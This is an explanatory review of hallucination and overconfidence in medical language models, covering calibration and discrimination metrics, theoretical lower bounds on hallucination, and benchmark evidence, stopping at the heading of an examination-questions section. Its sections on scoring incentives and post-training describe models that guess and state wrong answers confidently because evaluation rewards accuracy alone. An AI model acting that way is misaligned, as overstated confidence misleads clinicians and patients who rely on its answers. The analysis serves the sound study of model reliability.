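# Hallucination and Overconfidence in Medical Language Models: Does High Confidence Indicate Clinical Reliability?

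## What hallucination, confidence and calibration mean in medical text generation

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. Clinicians use these models to draft consultation notes, summarise records and look up treatments, and patients ask them medical questions directly. Most of the output is correct, but some is false or has no basis in the record being summarised, which is usually called hallucination.

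Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) note in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* that medical hallucinations often use the right specialist terms and follow an apparently coherent logic, so only an expert may notice them. If wrong answers came with low confidence, a doctor could check those answers and rely on the others. Testing whether this works requires evidence, but the result also depends on how confidence is defined and evaluated. Researchers measure confidence in several different ways, and scores that are excellent by one standard can be useless by another.

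### How a language model produces text

Language models process text as tokens, which are short pieces such as a common word, part of a rarer word or a digit. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the first token of the reply. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the next position. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the reply. *Word-Sequence Entropy* (2024), a paper on free-form medical answers, writes the probability of token $z_t$, given the query $x$ and all the tokens before it, as $p(z_t \mid z_{<t}, x)$.

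A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable one. At higher values, it picks at random but favors more probable tokens, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025) explain in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models* that a model gives probabilities over sequences of tokens, while a doctor wants probabilities over diagnoses. A probability of 0.9 on the token "pneumonia" means that the word is very likely to come next in the text, not that the patient has a 90% chance of pneumonia. The difference matters because a doctor would treat a 90% chance of pneumonia very differently from a 20% chance.

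Gao and colleagues tested how far the probability a model assigns to a word can differ from the probability that a patient has a disease. They turned the hospital records of 660 patients into text, asked two open models (Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama3-70B-chat) whether each patient had sepsis, an arrhythmia or heart failure, and recorded the probabilities of the tokens for "yes" and "no". In their main setting, these probabilities fell between 0.323 and 0.337 for every patient and distinguished patients with the disease from those without it no better than chance. A conventional statistical classifier trained on the same records did better on all three conditions. Both language models are now old, but better writing alone does not bring a newer model's word probabilities closer to the probability of disease.

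### Hallucination and omission

A hallucination is generated content that is false or unsupported by the source it should be based on. These are different failures, and people detect them in different ways.

An ambient scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, can write a note that conflicts with its source. *Beyond human ears*, an article on the risks of these scribes, describes notes that document examinations that never occurred. If a note reads "abdomen soft, non-tender" when nobody touched the patient's abdomen, the finding may be true, but it is still a hallucination because the consultation contained no such examination. The next doctor to read the note will rely on a check that nobody made. Detecting the error requires the recording or a memory of the visit, and medical knowledge doesn't help.

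*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) divides hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. Intrinsic hallucinations distort what the source contains. For example, reviewers in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found a summary that reported a positive HINTS examination (a bedside test of eye movements in patients with vertigo) when the original note reported a negative one. Extrinsic hallucinations add material that isn't in the source, such as follow-up with rheumatology and neurology in a summary of a note that mentioned neither. Additions can be true, but over 90% of those in the 2020 study, which looked at single-sentence summaries from the models of the time, were wrong.

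Generated text can conflict with medical knowledge even when there is no source document to compare it with. A wrong dose, for example, is an error whatever the patient's record contains. Kim and colleagues give the example of a model that recommended tetracycline for a woman 28 weeks pregnant with suspected Lyme disease, when amoxicillin is safe and effective in pregnancy. A pharmacist could catch this error without having seen the consultation.

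*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as agreement with the source and factuality as agreement with the world. A text can have one without the other. Amoxicillin is a sensible prescription for many infections, but a model that recommends it to a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy has contradicted its source. Conversely, a summary that copies a wrong dose from a referral letter is faithful but false.

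A hallucination rate means little unless readers know what the reviewers compared the text with. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, give the example of a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. Asked where Holmes lives, a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would mark the reply as a hallucination, while one who studies factual questions would mark it correct. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify what counts as true, how much of that the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. The transcript should presumably take precedence for a consultation note, and current prescribing guidance for a dosing question. Reviewers still disagree about borderline cases. For example, Kim and colleagues present "leg swelling" as a hallucinated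 symptom because the record had "edema", which can affect any part of the body.

A fabrication is a hallucination that invents a specific item, such as an examination finding, a drug or a reference. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) examines consultation notes drafted by OpenAI's GPT-4 and distinguishes fabrication from three other kinds of error, in which the note denies a relevant fact, supplies a cause that nobody gave, or mixes unrelated topics. It also grades errors by consequence, classing an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or management when left uncorrected.

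An omission is a clinically relevant fact in the source that the generated text leaves out. Asgari and colleagues count omissions separately from hallucinations. Their reviewers looked for hallucinations by checking each sentence of the note against the transcript, and for omissions by checking each sentence of the transcript against the note. The two rates therefore have different denominators, and their sum would have no clear meaning. Identifying omissions also takes more judgement, since every summary has to leave something out. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions, counts only missing information that safe and effective care requires.

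Not everyone separates omissions from hallucinations. The review *Large language models in healthcare* lists "clinically consequential omission" as a type of hallucination because a missing contraindication may do as much harm as an invented fact. Omissions can be that harmful, but a combined rate would hide a trade-off, since a model can invent fewer facts by writing less and omitting more. Confidence is also hard to use as a warning of omissions, because token probabilities cover only the text the model wrote, not an allergy it left out. Comparing several drafts might reveal the omission if some of them mentioned the allergy.

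### Forms of confidence

The most direct measure is token probability, the probability that the model assigned to a piece of text as it generated it. Multiple-choice examinations suit this measure well because the whole answer fits in one token. Fernandez-de-Retana, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?*, tested four open models on the MIR, the examination that Spanish medical graduates sit for specialty training posts. Each model had to reply with nothing but the number of an option. The researchers read off the probability $q_k$ of each option number as the first token and rescaled these so that they summed to one:

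$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{q_k}{\sum_j q_j}$$

If the four raw probabilities are 0.60, 0.15, 0.03 and 0.02, rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the leading option 0.60/0.80, or 0.75. That option is the model's answer, and 0.75 is its confidence. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) used the raw probability of the answer letter without rescaling, as the simplest measure an ordinary user could get. When they chose their models in May 2024, they had to leave out Claude and Gemini, which did not supply token probabilities to outside users.

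Written answers run to many tokens, and the natural extension is to multiply. The sequence probability of an answer $s$ with $L$ tokens, given a question $x$, is

$$P(s \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(s_l \mid s_{<l}, x)$$

No token's probability is greater than one, so an extra token can never raise the product and nearly always lowers it. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) describes the decline as exponential in the length of the answer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, the product is about 0.60 for ten tokens, 0.08 for fifty and 0.00004 for two hundred. A detailed paragraph therefore looks far less certain than a short reply, even when its tokens are just as probable.

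The common repair is to take the $L$-th root of the product, which *MARS* (2024) writes as

$$\tilde{P}(s \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(s_l \mid s_{<l}, x)^{1/L}$$

This gives 0.95 at all three lengths. However, the result is an average and no longer the probability of the answer, so it can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. For example, if a prescribing instruction has fifty tokens, of which 49 have a probability of 0.99 and the digit of the dose has 0.3, its length-normalised score is 0.97. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) cites work in which normalised scores still often failed to match people's judgements of correctness.

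Stated confidence is the number or words a model gives when asked how sure it is. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, prompted the model for an answer, then showed it that answer in a second prompt and asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. Bentegeac and colleagues asked for the answer and score together. Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, explicitly told the model that the number should be the probability that its chosen diagnosis was correct.

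A doctor can read such a number without access to the model's internals, which makes it attractive. But the model generates "95" token by token, just as it generates "amoxicillin", and nothing forces the number to match the probabilities behind the drug name. Boie and colleagues add that models differ in how they express certainty, so a 90 from one may not mean the same as a 90 from another.

Researchers can also ask the same question repeatedly, at a temperature above zero, and count how often the answers agree. If eight replies out of ten name pulmonary embolism, the confidence is 0.8. *Calibrated?* (2026), a study of how mentions of a patient's religion or sexual orientation distort medical answers, generated ten answers to each question in this way. The method works on any model, but it multiplies the computation required, and Bentegeac and colleagues consider dozens of repetitions impractical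 in a clinic. Repeated sampling also cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* measured agreement on a set of clinical problems and found that leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, were overconfident despite low accuracy. When the replies are free text, researchers must also decide which ones mean the same thing, a step that a method called semantic entropy automates.

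Most medical text doesn't state confidence as a number. In a drafted note or a reply to a patient, only the tone can suggest it, and the tone is usually assured. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes the output of language models as fluent, plausible and often indistinguishable from an expert's, which readers may well take as a sign of confidence. Researchers can compare that confidence with accuracy only if the wording contains something they can convert into a number, and a flat sentence such as "this patient has pneumonia" contains very little. Liu and colleagues ask evaluators to at least distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true" when they extract claims from a text.

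### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the observed share of correct answers. Of the answers that a well-calibrated model gives at 80%, 80% are right. To measure this, researchers sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

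$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and acc and conf are that bin's accuracy and mean confidence. A value of zero means perfect calibration. The number of bins is a free choice that can change the result slightly. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues use ten, while *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) uses fifteen.

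The vertical bars in the formula discard the direction of the gap between confidence and accuracy. A model that states 90% confidence on every answer and gets every answer right has an ECE of 0.10 and no errors. The formula therefore does not support Boie and colleagues' reading of an ECE of 0.10 as a rate of at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten. Detecting overconfidence, meaning average confidence above average accuracy, requires the sign of the gap.

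The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - y_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is the confidence in answer $i$ and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. The squaring makes confident errors expensive: a wrong answer at 95% adds 0.90 to the sum, against 0.30 for a wrong answer at 55%. Some studies apply the score to every answer option instead of only the chosen one. That version runs from 0 to 2, and on questions with four options a uniform guess scores 0.75. When Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.47 for one model and another paper reports 0.07, much of the difference may lie in the formula.

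Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average confidence level. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which clinicians may know from the evaluation of diagnostic tests. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

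AUROC depends only on the order of a model's confidence scores. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on models that handle medical images and text, cites clinical reporting guidance for the point that rescaling the scores without changing their order leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a good AUROC is not evidence of calibration. For example, halving every score would not change the AUROC.

### Two models with the same accuracy

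Suppose two models each answer the same 100 medical questions and get 90 right. Model A states 90% confidence on every answer. Model B states 70% confidence on 88 answers, all of which are right, and 40% on the other 12, of which 2 are right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.29 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.99 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.102 |

Model A has a single bin, with a confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.90, so its ECE is zero, the best possible score. But its ten wrong answers have the same confidence as its right ones, so every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, and the AUROC is 0.5. A doctor with time to check twelve answers would have to pick them at random and would expect to find about one of the ten errors.

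Model B is miscalibrated in both bins. The upper bin has a confidence of 0.70 and an accuracy of 1, a gap of 0.30. The lower bin has a confidence of 0.40 and an accuracy of 2/12, or about 0.17, a gap of 0.23. Weighted by bin size, the ECE is 0.88 × 0.30 + 0.12 × 0.23, or about 0.29. The AUROC is computed over 90 × 10 = 900 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 880 pairs, and the other 20 are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 890/900, or about 0.99. The doctor who checks the twelve answers at 40% confidence finds all ten errors.

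Model A has a slightly better Brier score than Model B. *Just how sure are you?* (2026), a study of stated confidence on questions about medical images, describes the score as penalising poor calibration and poor discrimination jointly, so the score alone cannot show which of the two is at fault. A standard decomposition separates them. It starts from the variance of the outcomes, 0.09 for both models, adds a penalty for miscalibration and subtracts a credit for separating the answers into groups of different accuracy. Model A has no penalty or credit, so its score stays at 0.09. Model B has a penalty of 0.0857 and a credit of 0.0733, which bring its score to 0.1024.

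Model B's fault is also easier to repair. Given enough answers known to be right or wrong, someone could relabel its 70% as 100% and its 40% as 17%. On these hundred questions, that would reduce the ECE to zero and the Brier score to 0.017, and leave the AUROC unchanged. The new labels might be less accurate on other questions. Relabelling cannot help Model A, because it gives every answer the same confidence.

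Both patterns appear in real tests. *Just how sure are you?* warns that a calibration method may do well merely by exploiting a dataset's average accuracy, as Model A does. SteerConf, one of the rival methods it compares, had a low ECE on one benchmark but an AUROC of only about 0.70, against 0.88 to 0.93 for the paper's own method. Nazzal's results are closer to Model B. On 108 trials with invented cases of Alzheimer-type disease or depression, OpenAI's gpt-4.1-nano was right 93.5% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 78.4%. Its ECE was a mediocre 0.15 and its AUROC a good 0.88.

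Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues found a case where ECE improved without a measurable change in AUROC. They gave the same 1,552 MIR questions to Google's Gemma-3-27B and its medically tuned version, MedGemma-27B. MedGemma was less confident, and its ECE was lower by 0.026. Its AUROC differed by 0.002, well within the margin of error, and it was 2.3 percentage points less accurate. The tuning had lowered confidence fairly uniformly on both right and wrong answers, so the lower ECE was not evidence that the model was better at telling them apart.

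When a clinician acts only on answers at or above some level of confidence, the errors that matter are those at or above that level. Neither ECE nor AUROC counts these confident errors directly. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) counts them at a threshold of 0.90, for models that return a probability with each answer. Solar Decide had a better AUROC than Kev 4B (0.81 against 0.78), but 10.8% of its answers at or above the threshold were wrong, against 3.0% of Kev 4B's. Kev 4B reached the threshold on only 199 of 1,273 questions, compared with 1,017 for Solar Decide.

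Clinical reliability is how often an output is correct and safe to act on, for a given task in a given setting. Whether high confidence indicates reliability depends on calibration, which is how well the confidence score matches accuracy, and discrimination, which is whether the score tends to be lower for wrong answers than for correct ones. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compared confidence methods on questions about medical images. It recommends putting calibration first when clinicians will see the score, and discrimination first when a system uses a cut-off to decide which questions to decline. The same method may not serve both purposes, since the one that discriminated best in those tests was among the worst calibrated on several models.

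## Theory: why language models state wrong answers with confidence

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers adjust the base model so that it answers questions, follows instructions and ideally admits when it doesn't know. Mathematical work on hallucination identifies a different cause at each stage. A base model that predicts text well will produce some false statements even if its training text contains only true ones. In post-training, the usual way of scoring models rewards them for guessing.

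### Facts that appear once in the training text

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) studies "arbitrary facts", which no rule can predict. The paper's example is what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. Someone who hasn't read about the lunch cannot work it out the way they could use arithmetic to tell that 17 is less than 252,395.

The argument starts from conditions as favourable to the model as possible: every training document is true and states at most one fact, the world never changes, and no prompt is misleading.

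1. Suppose a model trains on a million documents, and 200,000 of them state a fact that appears nowhere else. A statistical estimate that goes back to Alan Turing takes this share, 20%, as the chance that the next document of the same kind will state a fact that the first million did not contain.
2. A model whose output matches the statistics of the text must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements it has never read.
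3. Because the facts are arbitrary, the model cannot tell which of the unread statements are true.
4. Far more of them are false than true, since a person eats one lunch on a given Tuesday and fails to eat thousands of others. Nearly all of the 20% therefore falls on false statements.

In symbols, with a probability of at least 99% over possible training sets,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\geq\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$$

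where $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of documents $n$. The last two terms are small when false statements vastly outnumber true ones and the training set is large. The proof also assumes that no single unread fact is much likelier than the others.

Calibration here compares how often the model generates a statement with how often that statement occurs in ordinary text. The ECE measures something different, so a model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

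A model could hallucinate less than the bound's minimum for calibrated models if it were miscalibrated. For example, a model that only repeats facts from its training text never hallucinates, but it gives all its probability to statements that make up 80% of the text. Its miscalibration is therefore 0.20, which lowers the bound to zero. Kalai and Vempala also constructed a nearly calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than $\widehat{MF}$, so no proof of this general kind could establish a much higher minimum.

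The theorem does not explain errors on facts that appear often in the training text. The titles of published articles, for example, appear in many indexes, reference lists and web pages, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that such errors may come from limited capacity, since a model has to store a great deal besides titles.

The theorem also has an unusual standard of truth. In its framework, a fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce (*Innovation*, 2026). If that source still contained a dosing rule that guidelines had withdrawn, a model that repeated the rule would not count as hallucinating.

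### From generating text to judging it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extended the argument to all kinds of errors by comparing generating a statement with judging whether a given statement is valid.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones drawn from the distribution of the training text, and half are drawn at random from the set $\mathcal{E}$ of plausible errors. The model takes the test through its own probabilities. It labels a statement valid if it would generate that statement with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, and invalid otherwise. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of valid statements, then

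$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\mathrm{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is its error rate on the "is it valid" test. The last term, $\delta$, is a weak measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability the model assigns to the statements it labels valid and the total probability of those statements in the training distribution.

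The factor of two comes from the two ways of failing the test:

- **False statements labelled valid.** Each one makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. It therefore adds at least twice as much to the output errors as to the test errors.
- **Valid statements labelled invalid.** Suppose these make up 10% of ordinary text, and so 5% of the test. A calibrated model gives about 10% of its probability to everything below the threshold. Valid statements can take up at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that, so nearly all of the 10% goes to false ones.

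A model that misjudges 10% of the test will thus get roughly 20% of its output wrong, if errors far outnumber valid statements and $\delta$ is small. Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small because it adjusts the model to improve its predictions. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions.

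The comparison helps explain why models rarely misspell words but often get obscure dates wrong. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to judge it well. Some other errors occur because the model is poor, and a better model avoids them. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counted correctly. But reasoning cannot recover a birthday that the training text never mentioned.

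For such facts, the 2025 paper derives the earlier bound again and extends it to questions and to training text that includes "I don't know". If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may have memorised the facts that appeared once and make its errors on others. The number of facts that appeared once is used to estimate how many others are missing from the training text.

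A model can state a wrong answer in an assured tone while giving it a low probability. A calibrated base model that doesn't know a person's birthday should spread its probability over all 365 dates, at about 0.3% each. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates. Each date still reads like a fact because people state birthdays plainly and seldom write that they don't know them. Pretraining can therefore explain the assured tone of a wrong answer, but something else must explain a high probability on that answer.

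### An illustration with rare diseases and uncommon drug combinations

The bound suggests that base models should do worse on medical facts that few documents mention. Suppose the training text contains many questions about how far to reduce the dose of one drug when a patient also takes another. Thousands of documents cover the common pairs, but 30% of the examples concern pairs that each appear in only one case report. If users asked about drug pairs in the same proportions, a base model would give a wrong figure at least about 30% of the time. The same reasoning applies to the usual age of onset of a disease with only a few dozen known patients.

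The guarantee is weaker when a question has few possible wrong answers. The full bound in the 2025 paper subtracts a correction of $2/|\mathcal{E}_c|$, where $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. With a hundred possible wrong doses, the correction is only 0.02. A yes-or-no question, such as whether two drugs interact, has only one wrong answer, so the correction is 2 and the bound guarantees nothing.

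Another correction, $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, depends on the number $N$ of training examples. It is about 0.005 for a billion examples, 0.12 for a million and 0.90 for ten thousand. The theorem would therefore be almost uninformative if applied only to a small collection of specialist case reports.

Medical facts are also less arbitrary than birthdays. A drug that blocks a liver enzyme interacts predictably with drugs that the enzyme breaks down, so a model that has learned this rule may be right about a pair it has never read about. But clinicians at a rare-disease clinic ask about obscure facts far more often than those facts appear in ordinary text, which could push the model's error rate above the bound.

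### Why a model that can abstain need not hallucinate

Kalai and Vempala explicitly reject the reading that hallucination is inevitable, although the title of their 2023 paper suggests it. The 2025 paper describes a simple counterexample, a program that answers questions using a database and a calculator and says "I don't know" to all others. OpenAI's web article about the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain when uncertain.

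Such a model no longer matches the statistics of ordinary text, so it is miscalibrated in the theorem's sense. This is why Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write that models after post-training "should be poorly calibrated". This does not give clinicians a reason to accept unreliable confidence scores, because a model that declines every question it cannot answer could still attach accurate percentages to its other answers.

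The theorem also does not cover text that a model bases on a source document. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for hallucinations in such text, because software that can check statements against the source can also filter out the false ones. When an ambient scribe records an examination that never took place, for example, a checker could catch the error by comparing the note with the transcript. A reliable checker may be hard to build, but the bound on arbitrary facts does not rule it out.

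### When guessing pays

Whether a model abstains depends partly on how developers score it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $\lambda$ points and abstaining earns 0. An answer with a probability $p$ of being right has an expected score of

$$p - \lambda(1-p) = (1+\lambda)p - \lambda$$

Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

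| Penalty $\lambda$ | Answer if $p$ is above | Expected score of an answer with $p = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1/3 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 9 | 0.90 | −3.00 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, any answer with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". The middle row matches the marking rule of the Spanish residency examination. A penalty of 9 means one wrong answer cancels nine right ones, which may suit a question about an insulin dose better than one about the history of a disease.

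*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold and notes that it holds only if $p$ is the true probability of being right and the model follows the rule exactly. A model that overestimates $p$ will answer too often at any penalty above zero.

Most tests of language models set the penalty for a wrong answer at zero. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. Their 2026 paper shows the effect with two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table below gives scores under two penalties, calculated from the paper's percentages.

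| | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Wrong | 76.8% | 20.8% |
| Declined | 2.6% | 63.2% |
| Points per 100 questions, $\lambda = 0$ | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Points per 100 questions, $\lambda = 1/3$ | −5.0 | 9.1 |
| Points per 100 questions, $\lambda = 9$ | −670.6 | −171.2 |

o4-mini scores higher on accuracy alone, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers as the other model. Any penalty above about 0.08 per wrong answer reverses the order. At a penalty of 9, both models score lower than a model that declines every question.

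The same incentive can discourage developers from fixing the problem. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each SimpleQA question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from 28% to 9% of all questions but also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the change.

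The researchers also stated the scoring rule in the prompt. The models abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not enough. Without the consistency check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they were still overconfident even with the rule in the prompt.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests models independently, introduced AA-Omniscience to measure this behaviour. The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and penalises wrong answers. It is a general test of knowledge, not a medical one.

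Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals (*Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*). It therefore measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer, not how often it is wrong overall.

| Model | Reported in | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | September 2026 | 92% |
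| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | September 2026 | 51% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | October 2026 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October 2026 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | November 2026 | 59% |

The September figures come from Artificial Analysis, which says the fall from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra did not reduce accuracy. The October figures are from its post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, the November figure is from *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, and the two Gemini 4 rates also appear on its leaderboard. Google's earlier Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88%, so frequent guessing is not a fixed property of large models. Progress is uneven, however, as GPT-6.2 Astra guessed more often than GPT-6 Astra.

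These differences affect how often a reader sees a wrong answer. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the first has a rate of 50%, it answers 20 of the other 40 incorrectly and declines 20, so a quarter of its answers are wrong. If the second has a rate of 4%, it answers only one or two of the 40 incorrectly and declines the rest, so about 3% of its answers are wrong.

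However, a low rate is not evidence of knowledge. An earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard lists the small model MiniCPM5-1B at 1%, the lowest rate of all. A model that knows very little can reach such a rate by declining to answer nearly every question it would get wrong. The rate also does not measure how confident the models were in their wrong answers.

### How later training changes calibration

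The best-known evidence that post-training can worsen calibration is in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 technical report. One of its figures, which Kalai and Vempala reprint, compares GPT-4's probabilities for its answers with its accuracy on a multiple-choice test. The probabilities matched accuracy closely in the base model, but less closely after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that makes outputs more likely if they earn a reward.

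A simplified case shows how this can happen. Suppose that, on questions of a certain kind, option A is right 60% of the time and option B 40%. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, so the best the model can do is to give A a probability of 0.6. Now suppose training instead pays 1 point for each right answer. If the model picks A with probability $a$, its expected reward is

$$0.6a + 0.4(1-a) = 0.4 + 0.2a$$

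This is highest at $a = 1$. The model then always chooses A, with a token probability of 1, but is right only 60% of the time. Real training may not go this far, but a reward for accuracy alone pushes in this direction and can turn an uncertain guess into a confident error.

Newer evidence on how post-training affects confidence is mixed. In Kalai and colleagues' 2026 review of benchmarks, most models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions. That indicates severe overconfidence, but it does not isolate the effect of post-training, because the comparison includes no base models. Fernandez-de-Retana and colleagues isolated the effect of one kind of post-training by comparing Gemma-3-27B with MedGemma-27B, and found that it lowered confidence. Developers can also train models directly to use confidence better, as He and colleagues did with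 a model that abstains more often when the prompt demands more certainty.

Post-training can evidently raise or lower a model's confidence, so a calibration result for a base model, or for last year's version of a product, is weak evidence about the version a hospital is using now.

### Why the probability of a word is not the probability of a disease

Even a perfectly calibrated base model would reflect how often diseases appear in text, not how often patients have them. It would write "pneumonia" after a description of fever and cough as often as authors do, but authors do not write about diseases in proportion to how common they are. Doctors tend to publish a case report because the disease is rare or the presentation is unusual, while most ordinary colds are never written up.

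In Gao and colleagues' hospital study, the token probabilities stayed near 0.33 whichever disease the question named, although 43% of the patients had sepsis, 16% had an arrhythmia and 11% had heart failure. The ECE therefore depended largely on how common the disease was. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, it was 0.07 for sepsis, 0.18 for arrhythmia and 0.21 for heart failure. Despite the low ECE for sepsis, the average AUROC of the token probabilities was only 0.50, no better than chance.

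Asking the models to state a percentage did not help, with an average AUROC of 0.51. The stated percentages were also unstable. When the researchers added the patient's sex to the description, Llama3-70B-chat's ECE for heart failure fell from 0.77 to 0.01. A model can get an ECE this low by giving every patient a figure close to the overall prevalence, which doesn't help a doctor distinguish one patient from another.

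The models held some useful information that the probability of the word "yes" did not convey. Gao and colleagues trained a conventional classifier on the numerical representations that the models form internally from each patient's description. For sepsis, it did nearly as well as a classifier trained on the raw records.

Doctors' estimates are not a safe standard either. In 2023, *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* compared a language model with 553 clinicians. In a case of suspected pneumonia, the reference probability before testing was 25% to 42%, but the model's median estimate was 72% and the clinicians' was 80%. After a negative test, the reference range was 10% to 19%, while the model's median fell to 25% and the clinicians' to 50%. A model's estimate can therefore be more accurate than a doctor's and still be far too high to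 guide treatment.

### What theory can show about a particular clinical model

The theory is most useful for deciding where to look for errors. It suggests testing a clinical model on facts that few documents mention, such as those about rare diseases, as well as on common facts. Kalai and colleagues report that experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely support the link between hallucination, calibration and facts seen only once in training. The scoring argument also suggests checking whether the developer selected the model on tests that penalise wrong answers.

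Theory cannot give an error rate for a particular product. To calculate the bound, a hospital would need to know how many of the relevant facts appear exactly once in the training text, as well as a measure of miscalibration that Kalai and Vempala describe as computationally intractable for many models. The bound would still apply only to the base model, before post-training and without any search tool or patient record. It would also count a wrong date of discovery and a wrong dose as equal errors.

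A lower bound on the number of errors does not show which answers are wrong. Two models with the same hallucination rate can differ completely in discrimination. To measure how well its own model discriminates, a clinic needs questions with known answers and a record of the model's confidence in its answer to each one.

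## Examination questions: does confidence track correctness?

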